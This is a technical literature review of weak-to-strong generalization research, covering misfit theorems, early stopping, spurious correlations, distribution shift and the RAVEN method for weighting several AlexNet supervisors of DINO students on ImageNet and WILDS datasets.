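Liu and Alahi judge a group of supervisors partly by the accuracy of its combined labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, argue that this can be misleading, because a student doesn't learn all of a supervisor's errors. They class co-supervised learning with the methods that set supervisors' weights by hand or by heuristic, and ask what the weights should depend on.

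Their theory covers students that fit a linear model by minimizing squared error. In the simplest case, a supervisor's error $e$ has a part $Pe$ that the student can represent and a part $Qe$ that it cannot. The mean squared errors of the two models are then

$$\text{supervisor: }\|Pe\|^2+\|Qe\|^2,\qquad \text{student: }A+\|Pe\|^2$$

The constant $A$ is the error the student would have even with correct labels. The student filters out $Qe$ and inherits $Pe$, so a supervisor with large errors in $Qe$ can be a better teacher than a more accurate one with errors in $Pe$. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

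They also prove that unlabelled data cannot in general reveal which supervisors to trust. In their example, $u$, $z$ and $v$ are independent coin flips with values of 1 or −1, and the student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. Two supervisors give the labels

$$g_1=2u+z+v,\qquad g_2=-2u+z-v$$

The correct answer is either $\tfrac12u+v$ or its negative. Both supervisors' labels are the same in the two cases, and so is any student trained on them. But if the first answer is correct, learning from $g_1$ raises the mean squared error from 3.25 to 4.25, and if its negative is correct, learning from $g_1$ lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25. The best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 in one case and 3/8 in the other, and we cannot tell from any amount of unlabelled data which mixture to use.

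Some correct labels can settle the matter, and the number required depends on the supervisors rather than on the size of the student. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ correct labels, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

$$\frac{v_0^2\,(m-1)}{n}$$

where $v_0^2$ is an upper limit on the mean squared value of the labels. For eight supervisors the factor $m-1$ is 7, whether the student has 768 features or many more.

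This analysis doesn't apply directly to co-supervised learning, because Li and Cai give each supervisor one weight for all inputs, whereas Liu and Alahi pick a supervisor for each image and train their student on cross-entropy. A specialist for 125 categories can be right on at most 12.5% of ImageNet, so it would look nearly worthless under a single weight, but it may be the best available supervisor for its own categories. The warning about unlabelled data is still relevant, because Liu and Alahi's student chooses its supervisors without any correct labels. A small set of correctly labelled images could at least show whether it chooses well.

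Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data and reported no results on images. In one constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors show the same pattern.

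## Why the student outperforms AlexNet: explanations tested from 2023 to 2026

Even with a single supervisor, it matters which of the supervisor's errors a student copies, because any explanation of why OpenAI's students outperformed AlexNet has to account for the errors they didn't copy.

### Errors a student can reproduce

Burns and colleagues studied copying with artificial supervisors on the SciQ science questions. They extracted features from a mid-sized language model of the GPT-4 family and trained each supervisor, a linear probe, on only the first $k$ features. The student was a linear probe on those features plus others, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 examples with correct labels and the student on the supervisors' hard labels for 13,000 others.

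These students improved very little on their supervisors. On test questions, they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped correct labels until the set was only as accurate as the supervisor's labels. Students trained on this set became much more accurate than its labels. In a third test, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student, which had all the features, ended close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips because it averaged out the random errors but kept the reproducible ones.

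Tests with whole language models gave consistent results. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places, and PGR varied widely between the sets. Students quickly learned errors placed on the longest prompts, which are easy to recognise, but when the errors were random, accuracy often kept rising throughout training. In the most extreme test, every prompt included the supervisor's answer, which made it trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with naive training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

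These findings concern language, but they suggest what to expect from AlexNet and DINO. Suppose AlexNet labels 25 of 40 husky photographs correctly and labels the other 15 as malamutes. If the DINO features don't distinguish those 15 photographs from the rest, the probe fits the labels best by predicting husky for all 40, which corrects all 15 mistakes. If the 15 all show snow and the features encode snow, the probe can learn to label huskies in snow as malamutes. If AlexNet instead labels 25 of the 40 huskies as malamutes, the probe will tend to predict malamute for all 40, including the 15 that AlexNet labelled correctly.

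AlexNet's real mistakes are probably a mixture of these cases. The accuracy of OpenAI's image students falls between the levels expected from full copying and full correction. But copying may not explain the whole shortfall, because even if the errors were random, the probe would have only about 23 correct labels per category instead of 40. Burns and colleagues could have separated the two effects by replacing only AlexNet's wrong labels with random wrong ones and retraining the probe, but they report no such test on images.

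### The misfit theorem

In 2024, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student's improvement can be at least as large as its misfit, the distance between its predictions and the weak labels. Their theorem covers tasks where the models predict a number and the loss is squared error.

Let $f(x)$ be the correct value for input $x$ and $w(x)$ the supervisor's label. $V$ is the set of functions the student can learn, for example all linear functions of its frozen features. Training picks the function $s$ in $V$ that is closest to the weak labels on average:

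$$s=\arg\min_{v\in V}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v-w)^2\big]$$

The theorem requires $V$ to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. $V$ must also contain $f$, so that the student could represent the correct answer exactly. This second condition is called realizability.

The proof starts by moving a small step $t$ from $s$ towards $f$. The new function is a weighted average of $s$ and $f$, so it is in $V$ and cannot be closer to $w$ than $s$ is:

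$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s+t(f-s)-w)^2\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[(s-w)^2\big]$$

Expanding the left side, cancelling the common term and dividing by $t$ gives

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(s-w)(f-s)\big]+t\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-s)^2\big]\ge 0$$

This holds for arbitrarily small $t$, so $\mathbb{E}[(s-w)(f-s)]$ cannot be negative. The supervisor's error contains the same product:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w-f)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(s-w)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(s-f)^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(s-w)(f-s)\big]$$

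Dropping the last term, which is zero or positive, and rearranging gives the result:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-f)^2\big]}_{\text{student's error}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(w-f)^2\big]}_{\text{supervisor's error}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-w)^2\big]}_{\text{misfit}}$$

For example, if two inputs are equally common and the student can only predict the same number for both, its best fit is the average of their weak labels.

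| Correct values | Weak labels | Student's predictions | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the first row, the supervisor's errors are −1 and +3. The student copies their average, +1, but cannot copy the difference between them, so the mean squared error falls from 5 to 1, exactly as the theorem predicts. In the second row, the student can reproduce the supervisor's labels perfectly, so misfit is zero and the error does not fall, as in Burns and colleagues' first test with shared features.

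In the third row, the realizability condition fails because the student cannot represent the correct answer. The supervisor is right, so the same misfit of 4 now measures how much worse the student does than the supervisor. Researchers can measure misfit without correct labels, so they could use the theorem to estimate a student's improvement on a task that nobody can grade, but they would first need to know that the student can represent the correct answer.

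Charikar and colleagues also proved a looser version of their result for students that can only come close to the correct answer and see a limited number of weak labels. Its extra error terms shrink as the student's best possible fit improves and the number of labels grows. In their experiments on synthetic data, the gain was almost equal to the misfit. They also tested molecular property prediction and some language tasks, but no image tasks.

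### From squared error to classification

Image classifiers output probabilities and usually train on cross-entropy, so the squared-error theorem doesn't cover them. Abhijeet Mulgund and Chirag Pabbaraju extended it in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. They measure misfit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions:

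$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}$$

If $g$ gives the correct probabilities, $w$ the supervisor's and $s$ the student's, their result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(g,s)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[H(g,w)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,w)\big]$$

As before, the student must be able to represent the correct answer, and the set of functions it can learn must be convex. The student must also be trained to minimize $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,w)$, with its own probabilities first. Naive training amounts to minimizing $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w\,\|\,s)$ instead, so the theorem doesn't apply to OpenAI's experiment. It doesn't apply to hard labels either, because $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,w)$ is infinite if the student gives any probability to a class that the label rules out.

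Ordinary probes also fail the convexity condition. The average of two probes' probabilities is generally something that no single probe can produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train $k$ probes, or heads, together and mix their outputs:

$$s(x)=\sum_{a=1}^{k}\lambda_a\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_a h(x)\big),\qquad \lambda_a\ge 0,\quad \sum_a\lambda_a=1$$

Here $h(x)$ is the frozen feature vector, $W_a$ holds the weights of one head, and softmax turns that head's scores into probabilities. With only $k$ heads, the guarantee has an extra error term proportional to $\sqrt{c/k}$ for $c$ classes, provided the heads' probabilities stay far enough from zero.

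This error term is very large in practice because the constants in the proof make it at least $c^2/(2\sqrt{k})$. With $k = 100$ heads, that is 5 for a 10-class task and 50,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Uniform guessing gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3 and 6.9 on these tasks, so the guarantee is vacuous for both. Mulgund and Pabbaraju remark that their empirical results look much tighter than the theorem. Experiments of this size can show whether gain and misfit rise together, but they don't test the guarantee.

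### AlexNet, DINO and 100 heads

For their vision experiment, Mulgund and Pabbaraju used AlexNet as the supervisor and OpenAI's two DINO students, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8. They tested the students on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They trained AlexNet once on correct labels, then trained each student's 100 heads on AlexNet's labels and averaged the results over ten runs.

On both datasets, ViT-B/8 had the larger misfit, the lower test loss and the higher accuracy. This agrees with the theory, although the theory does not guarantee higher accuracy, since a student can lower its loss without changing any of its top predictions. In similar experiments on four language datasets, where GPT-2 supervised three larger GPT-2 models, misfit also rose as test loss fell.

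However, each image dataset has only two students, so the trend rests on one comparison per dataset. ViT-B/8 also has better features than ResNet-50, which would lower its loss even if misfit explained nothing. A more convincing test would keep the student fixed and vary the supervisor or the kind of errors in its labels.

Measured against the real labels, the reduction in loss was consistently smaller than the misfit, whereas the theorem requires it to be at least as large. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this gap to a failure of the realizability condition, because even students trained on correct labels had a substantial test loss. When they used the predictions of the best such student as the correct answers, the reduction in loss matched the misfit more closely. This supports their explanation, but the substitution makes the condition true by construction.

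They also varied the number of heads on ViT-B/8 from 1 to 100. On CIFAR-10, the difference between misfit and gain shrank as they added heads, then levelled off, but there was no such trend on ImageNet. They suspect that 100 heads are too few for 1,000 classes, which is plausible given the error term.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju's ViT-B/8 student had higher ImageNet accuracy than the 64.2% that Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had published. Mulgund and Pabbaraju say the two experiments differed only in how the probe was trained. They minimized the reversed divergence with 100 heads, while OpenAI minimized cross-entropy with one. They leave a direct comparison of the two methods to future work. OpenAI's released code also beats the published figure without the new loss, so the loss may not explain the improvement.

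### Stopping before the noise arrives

The misfit theorems describe a student that has finished training, but a student may also avoid some errors because it stops training before learning them. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed this effect for linear regression with stochastic gradient descent.

A linear student learns fastest along the directions in which its features vary most. Suppose the learning rate times the variance is 0.1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. After 50 updates, the student has learned 99.5% of what the labels contain in the first direction and about 5% in the second. After 5,000 updates, it has learned more than 99% in both. If the correct answer depends only on the first direction, everything the labels contain in the second is error, and stopping after 50 updates keeps the student from learning most of it.

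In the analysis, the student inherits all of the supervisor's error along the directions it has learned, but only a small fraction along the rest. More training teaches the student more of the task but also adds noise. In a simulation with 100 dimensions, the student did best with an intermediate amount of training, and early stopping mattered most when the task depended on few directions.

Wu and colleagues assume that both models can represent the correct answer, so the supervisor is wrong only because it learned from limited, noisy data. Under this assumption, PGR approaches 100% as the supervisor's training set grows. AlexNet trained on 1.28 million images, yet OpenAI's students recovered only about half of the gap. Limited data probably doesn't explain most of AlexNet's errors, since ResNet-50 is far more accurate after training on the same images.

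Another result in the same paper covers supervisors with blind spots. Let the vector $w_*$ stand for the correct answer. $\Pi_T^{\perp}$ keeps the part of it that the supervisor cannot represent, and $\Pi_S$ keeps what the student can. Compared with learning from correct labels, learning from even a perfectly trained supervisor then costs the student

$$\tfrac12\,\big\|\Pi_S\,\Pi_T^{\perp}\,w_*\big\|^2$$

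and no number of weak labels reduces this cost. In this linear model, the student can remove the supervisor's noise but cannot learn anything to which the supervisor is blind.

Wu and colleagues also ran an ImageNet experiment with AlexNet as the supervisor. They used a split the same size as OpenAI's and trained linear probes for 20 epochs at a fixed learning rate of 0.001. Three of the five students were DINO networks, a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers with patches 16 pixels wide. The other two, RegNetY-16GF and EfficientNet-B4, came from a public collection of image classifiers, so they had presumably seen ImageNet's labels in pretraining.

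The more accurate networks needed fewer feature directions to keep 90% of their accuracy, which fits the assumption that a strong model concentrates what matters for the task in a few directions. Measurements of performance gap recovered (PGR) during training then showed that students closed part of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling.

This PGR isn't comparable with OpenAI's, because Wu and colleagues calculated it from test loss instead of accuracy:

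$$\text{PGR}_{\text{loss}}=\frac{L_{\text{weak}}-L_{\text{weak-to-strong}}}{L_{\text{weak}}-L_{\text{strong}}}$$

A student that learns from AlexNet's soft labels may spread its probability over many classes, which raises its loss even when its top prediction is right. The ceiling model is also still training while Wu and colleagues track PGR, so a change in the ratio can come from either model. They base their claim about early stopping on the simulation, not on the ImageNet curves. It is therefore still a prediction that a DINO probe supervised by AlexNet has a best stopping point, and OpenAI's different epoch counts for its two students don't test it.

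### Learning hard patterns from easy images

In a different theory, the student can learn what its supervisor cannot represent. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies simplified images made of three patches, two with patterns related to the label and one with noise. Some patterns are easy to learn and others are hard. In the paper's illustration, a dog's face is easy and its tail is hard, because the tail is small or often out of view.

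The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, which applies one filter to each patch and adds up the results. Hard patterns appear with both positive and negative signs, so a linear filter cannot use them, and the supervisor does no better than chance on images that contain only hard patterns. It is nearly always right on images with an easy pattern, including those that also contain a hard one. The student is a two-layer network whose filters can respond to the two signs separately. It learns the hard patterns from the correctly labelled images that contain both kinds, and can then recognise hard patterns on their own.

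Oh and colleagues prove that, with a large training set, the student passes through a stage in which it predicts the correct label for every training image, including those the supervisor mislabelled. At that stage, its test error is close to zero. In their simulations, further training then reduced accuracy to about the supervisor's level or below, though they did not prove that this happens. They suggest that correctly labelled images contribute little to the loss once the student fits them, so the mislabelled ones have a growing influence on training.

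In the simulation, the supervisor was 85.1% accurate. A student trained on 75 weak labels memorised them and did no better than the supervisor. With 2,000 labels, the student also memorised them but overtook the supervisor. With 20,000, its accuracy was nearly perfect early in training and then declined.

The only image experiment by Oh and colleagues used a modified version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness to make them hard to recognize, replaced the borders with noise and placed two digits side by side. The digits in each pair were both odd or both even, and the models had to tell which. A small fully connected network trained on 500 correct labels supervised a convolutional network that started from random weights. The table shows averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

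| Weak labels | Supervisor | Student | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% (0.45) | 84.62% (3.95) | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.93% (0.13) | 88.34% (1.28) | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.42% (1.50) | 88.46% (2.85) | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.69% (0.52) | 87.44% (2.73) | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% (1.39) | 86.55% (1.22) | +0.7 |

The gain at 1,000 labels is about four standard errors. The student's decline between 1,000 and 2,500 labels is less certain, at a little over two standard errors. Every student trained for 300 epochs, and the table gives only final accuracies, so the experiment tests the effect of adding labels but not the predicted early peak.

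DINO probes cannot learn new filters, because their features are frozen. They could still benefit from images that contain both easy and hard patterns. AlexNet might recognise a husky by its face, while the DINO features for the same photograph also describe its build and coat. The probe could then identify a husky facing away from the camera. Nobody has checked whether the AlexNet mistakes that DINO students correct are of this kind.

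### Too few labels to copy the supervisor

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a student needs any advantage to outperform its supervisor. In their first model, the supervisor and the student are the same kind of linear model with the same $p$ features, and both fit their training labels exactly. They differ only in their data, since the student trains on $m$ new inputs labeled by the supervisor.

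If the supervisor's weights are $\hat\beta_T$, the student's are

$$\hat\beta_S=P\,\hat\beta_T$$

where $P$ projects onto the directions that the $m$ inputs span. Once $m$ reaches $p$, the inputs span every direction and the student is an exact copy. With fewer inputs it keeps only part of the supervisor's weights, and it may lose more error than signal.

An example with two features shows this. The features have variances 4 and 1, the correct weights are (1, 0), and the supervisor's weights are (1, 1), so the supervisor's squared error is 1. A student trained only on the input (2, 1) gets weights (1.2, 0.6), and its error is $4\times0.2^2+1\times0.6^2=0.52$. Training on a second input in another direction would let the student recover the supervisor's weights, and its error would return to 1.

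The filtering works only if some directions vary more than others, since the student tends to keep the high-variance ones. In simulations with 400 features whose variances fell off gradually, and a moderate amount of label noise, students overtook the supervisor at about 17 weak labels. Their advantage disappeared as the number of labels approached 400. When the variances fell off more steeply and the labels were noisier, students did better than the supervisor with one or two labels, worse with roughly 3 to 29, and better again with more.

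This mechanism probably does little in OpenAI's experiment. The ViT-B/8 probe learns 768 weights for each category from 40,000 images, each with a soft-label value for that category, or about 52 images per weight. If AlexNet and the student had the same features and trained on squared error, the student would copy AlexNet exactly. The difference between their features is a more likely obstacle to copying.

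In Zeinalpour and Najafi's second model, each network has its own random features. When the student has fewer features than labels, adding labels can only help, but the student needs sufficiently more features than the supervisor to improve on it. The ViT-B/8 student outperforms AlexNet even though its probe receives only 768 features and AlexNet's final layer receives 4,096. A count of random features is evidently a poor guide to learned features. Zeinalpour and Najafi tested both models only in simulations.

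### More labels and longer training

The explanations can all be partly right, but they make different predictions about what would happen if AlexNet labelled many more photographs.

| Explanation | Effect of many more weak labels | Evidence from images |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors average out and reproducible ones remain | Accuracy rises until mainly reproducible errors are left | None; tests used language models |
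| The student cannot represent some of the errors (misfit) | The gain remains however many labels there are | Misfit and gain rose together on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the predicted minimum gain failed |
| The student stops before learning the noise | The gain remains if the amount of training stays limited | PGR under AlexNet, measured by loss; best stopping point shown only in simulation |
| Easy patterns help the student learn hard ones | Very high accuracy early, then a decline with long training | Rise and fall with the number of labels on modified MNIST; early peak shown only in simulation |
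| There are too few labels to copy the supervisor | The gain disappears if the models share features | None; simulations only |

An experiment could distinguish between several of these predictions by varying the number of new photographs separately from the number of passes over them. If accuracy fell with repeated passes but not with new photographs, overtraining would be the more likely cause. If accuracy levelled off below the ceiling in both cases, a better explanation would be that the student can use the DINO features to reproduce AlexNet's errors. Measuring how often the student repeats AlexNet's wrong answers, as well as how often the two agree, would show the copying directly.

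## Supervisors trained on different data, 2025

In OpenAI's experiment, AlexNet labelled the same kind of photographs it had trained on. Human supervisors may not have this advantage. For example, a radiologist used to one type of scanner can misread images from another. In October 2025, Jeon and colleagues at EPFL and Seoul National University tested how well weak-to-strong generalization works under such a distribution shift.

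They measure the shift by its effect on a model $f$:

$$\Delta R(f)=R_{\text{new}}(f)-R_{\text{old}}(f)$$

Here $R_{\text{old}}$ is the model's expected loss on the kind of data the supervisor was trained on, and $R_{\text{new}}$ is its expected loss on the kind the supervisor labels. The student's training and test images are both of the new kind, so only the supervisor is used on a kind of image it wasn't trained on. The ceiling comes from training on correct labels for the new images.

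### Damaged photographs

ImageNet-C contains ImageNet's validation photographs with artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression. AlexNet, trained on clean photographs, labelled one type of damaged photograph at a time for a DINO ResNet-50 student. In one version of the experiment, Jeon and colleagues used the public AlexNet and five random splits into training and test images. In the other, they retrained AlexNet's classification head from five random starts. On average across the two versions, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of damage.

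The figure of 11 is not robust, because PGR was negative for 6 types in the first version and 14 in the second, and three of the 11 averages (for spatter, snow and fog) are within half a percentage point of zero. A more reliable finding is that the student gained very little from most of the labels. For 15 of the 19 types, PGR was below 6% in both versions, compared with 74% on clean photographs. The accuracies in this table are from the first version.

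| Photographs | AlexNet | Strong ceiling | PGR, public AlexNet | PGR, retrained heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.3% | 64.0% | 74.0% | – |
| Altered saturation | 45.7% | 59.7% | 44.4% | 20.9% |
| Elastic distortion | 40.2% | 52.6% | 19.6% | −1.3% |
| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 53.0% | 9.6% | −4.4% |
| Pixelation | 29.1% | 49.4% | 5.5% | −1.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1% | 40.1% | −1.0% | −2.2% |
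| Glass blur | 10.7% | 30.9% | −9.0% | −7.8% |

When the student did worse than AlexNet, the margin was small, and the largest drop in the second version was 1.7 points, on glass blur. The student fell much further short of a probe trained on correct labels. With Gaussian noise, that probe reached 40%, so the DINO features still distinguished many categories, but AlexNet's labels were right only about 5% of the time and the student did no better.

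These results don't separate the effect of unfamiliar images from the effect of an inaccurate supervisor. Damaging the images makes AlexNet less accurate, and Liu and Alahi had already found that PGR falls with the supervisor's accuracy even when there is no shift. Jeon and colleagues don't compare AlexNet on JPEG-compressed images with a supervisor that is only 38% accurate on clean photographs, which would be a useful control.

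### Misleading backgrounds

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) came closer to isolating the mismatch. It kept the supervisor and the test images the same and varied only the student's training images. The experiments used images in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the correct label. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and 5% of the training images break the pattern. A supervisor trained on these images may rely on the background and mislabel the exceptions.

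Their theory covers linear regression. In its simplest case, the student has plenty of weak labels, and its background features have nothing in common with the supervisor's. The reduction in error from supervisor to student is then proportional to

$$b+m\left[(\eta_{\text{test}}-\eta_{\text{sup}})^2-(\eta_{\text{stu}}-\eta_{\text{sup}})^2\right]$$

The three $\eta$ are the minority's shares of the test images, the supervisor's training images and the student's training images. Here $b$ is the number of background features the supervisor uses, and $m$ measures how far apart the two groups lie in those features. The last term measures how much the mismatch hurts the student. If the minority makes up 50% of the test images, 40% of the supervisor's training images and 10% of the student's, the bracket equals −0.08. The student then does worse than its supervisor whenever $m$ is more than 12.5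 times $b$, no matter how many labels it gets.

According to the formula, a supervisor trained on data with a 5% minority should label images that also have a 5% minority. Balanced images would make the student worse, presumably because they include many more of the cases the supervisor gets wrong. Those errors correlate with the background, so the student can learn them.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with up to ten pairs of frozen networks. When the supervisor was trained on the original unbalanced images, the student's average gain was positive if its own images were equally unbalanced, and it shrank as the minority's share of those images grew to half. When the supervisor was trained on balanced images, the gain was larger the more balanced the student's images were. Both trends agree with the theory, but the first could also occur because an unbalanced supervisor's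 labels become less accurate as the minority grows, and the second because an unbalanced training set can harm a student even if its labels are correct.

Liu and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which is to train the student as usual and then retrain it on the images it is most confident about. The retraining uses a gentler loss, generalized cross-entropy:

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the student's probability for the weak label. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, while a larger $q$ limits the penalty for disagreeing with the label. At $p = 0.01$, the loss is 4.6 with cross-entropy and 1.4 with $q = 0.7$. Retraining raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on a dataset of faces to 11.7% on ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet objects with misleading backgrounds. When an unbalanced supervisor had labelled balanced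 images, the confidence filter removed a larger share of the minority, which brought the mixture closer to that of the supervisor's training data.

### How RAVEN weights its supervisors

Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN (robust adaptive weighting), uses several supervisors and learns how much to trust each one. In the main experiments, the supervisors were AlexNets that differed only in their random seeds and training settings. Their accuracies were within about 2% of each other on familiar images but varied much more on unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points on wildlife photographs from new locations. Accuracy on familiar images therefore gives little indication of which supervisor to trust.

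The student trains on a weighted average of the supervisors' soft labels:

$$\mathcal{L}=H\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i\,g_i,\;p\Big),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i=1$$

The label from supervisor $i$ is $g_i$, its weight is $\theta_i$, and $p$ is the student's prediction. Each supervisor has one weight for all images. Training has two stages:

1. In the warm-up, the student's probe trains only on images for which all the supervisors make the same first choice. The weights stay equal, at $1/M$. This stage takes 10%, 20% or 50% of the training, depending on which works best on validation images.
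2. The probe then trains on all the images. After each batch, the program updates the probe and the weights by one step each. It raises any weight below one millionth to that value and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so from the weights' point of view the loss is a simple sum:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i\,C_i,\qquad C_i=\mathbb{E}\big[H(g_i,p)\big]$$

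Suppose three supervisors have $C_i$ values of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, and each starts with a weight of 1/3. A step of size 0.1 subtracts 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18 from the weights, which become 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28 after rescaling. The actual steps are at least 100 times smaller. If the $C_i$ values stay the same, the first supervisor's weight keeps growing, because the loss is lowest when that supervisor has all the weight. The student then learns mainly from that supervisor and comes to agree with it more, which lowers its $C_i$ further.

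This feedback is the reason for the warm-up. An untrained probe's predictions are nearly random, so the supervisor that matched them best would gain weight by chance. Labels on which several supervisors agree are probably more accurate than the rest, so training on them first gives the probe a better basis for comparing supervisors. But AlexNets trained on the same images can also share mistakes, which the student then learns during the warm-up.

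### Where the weights end up

By the end of training, RAVEN usually gave the largest weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the student's test images, although it had no correct labels to measure accuracy with. Jeon and colleagues explain this by assuming that the average of the supervisors' labels usually has the same top choice as the best supervisor, and that the best supervisor is also the most confident. A student trained on the average will then agree most with the best supervisor, so that supervisor's labels give the lowest loss.

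However, the cost $C_i$ measures agreement and confidence, which a supervisor can have without being accurate. If two of three supervisors confidently make the same mistakes, the student will learn those mistakes from the average, and the more accurate third supervisor will lose weight. In Li and Cai's linear model, too, disagreements between supervisors cannot reveal an error they all share, and such an error can change which weights are best.

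RAVEN sometimes chose the wrong supervisor on the wildlife photographs and tissue images, but never on the satellite images. In the runs where it did, the supervisors' accuracies varied more than in the successful runs, so its mistakes tended to come when the choice mattered most. The standard deviation of the accuracies was 9.8 points instead of 7.1 on the wildlife photographs and 6.9 instead of 3.4 on the tissue images.

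Even so, RAVEN did about as well as a student trained only on the most accurate supervisor, which a researcher could identify only with correct labels. RAVEN averaged 52.0% accuracy over the three datasets, and the other student averaged 51.7%. Using a separate weight for every combination of supervisor and image lowered RAVEN's average to 50.1%, although it should allow finer choices. Jeon and colleagues suspect that so many weights are hard to train.

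### Wildlife, tissue and satellite images

The three datasets come from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues for distribution shifts that occur in practice. Ecologists, for example, train models on photographs from existing camera traps and then use them on photographs from new ones. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives the number of categories in each dataset:

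- iWildCam contains camera-trap photographs of 182 animal species. The shift is to cameras in new locations.
- Camelyon17 contains images of tissue that either does or doesn't include a tumour. The shift is to a different hospital.
- FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of land use. The shift in this experiment is to a different period.

Jeon and colleagues trained AlexNet on each dataset's training set. They randomly split the images from the new locations, hospital or period into 70% for training the student, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. The student was a linear probe on DINO's ViT-B/8, and the results are averages over ten runs. Bootstrapping, another method from Burns and colleagues, trains an intermediate student (here the DINO ResNet-50) on AlexNet's labels, then uses it to label the images for the final student. Co-supervision and the larger version of RAVEN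 used five supervisors on Camelyon17 and seven on the other datasets.

| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW | Average PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 43.83% | 66.90% | 26.18% | – |
| Naive training | 46.82% | 67.83% | 25.68% | 1.8% |
| AdaptConf | 47.92% | 67.85% | 25.57% | 2.4% |
| Confidence loss | 47.97% | 68.90% | 24.75% | 2.8% |
| Bootstrapping | 48.76% | 70.84% | 25.97% | 6.7% |
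| Equal average of three supervisors | 49.38% | 72.18% | 27.54% | 10.4% |
| Co-supervision | 49.83% | 70.00% | 28.70% | 12.5% |
| RAVEN, three supervisors | 52.79% | 73.67% | 29.46% | 16.1% |
| RAVEN, five or seven supervisors | 55.46% | 73.45% | 31.85% | 19.3% |
| Strong ceiling | 94.76% | 97.93% | 59.72% | – |

With naive training, the student scored 3.0 points above AlexNet on iWildCam, 0.9 above on Camelyon17 and 0.5 below on FMoW. AlexNet's average accuracy has a standard error of about 2.1, 1.6 and 0.9 points on these datasets, respectively, so none of the differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. The confidence losses hardly helped, probably because a student trained on such poor labels has few good predictions to reinforce.

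RAVEN with three supervisors was 3.8 to 6.0 points more accurate than naive training. Jeon and colleagues report a 55% improvement over the equal average, but this is the relative increase in PGR from 10.4% to 16.1%. In accuracy, RAVEN beat the equal average by 1.5 to 3.4 points. The ten runs are not independent, because each shares two of its three supervisors with the next.

Averaging the labels helped most when RAVEN's parts were added one at a time, raising average PGR from 1.8% to 10.4%. Learning the weights then raised it to 14.3%, and the warm-up raised it to 16.1%. The evidence for the warm-up is mixed, since it raised accuracy by 1.4 points on Camelyon17 and 0.7 on iWildCam but lowered it by 0.3 on FMoW.

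Co-supervision's published PGR on FMoW is 13.2%, but the accuracies in the table give only 7.5%, probably because Jeon and colleagues measured its gain from the average accuracy of its own specialists, which may have been lower than the supervisor accuracy in the table. Accuracy is a safer basis for comparison, and RAVEN is more accurate than co-supervision on all three datasets, even with only three supervisors. Co-supervision also had extra information, since each specialist had trained on a particular group of cameras, hospitals or years. Jeon and colleagues used Liu and Alahi's DomainNet version of co-supervision, which picks the specialist that agrees most with the student.

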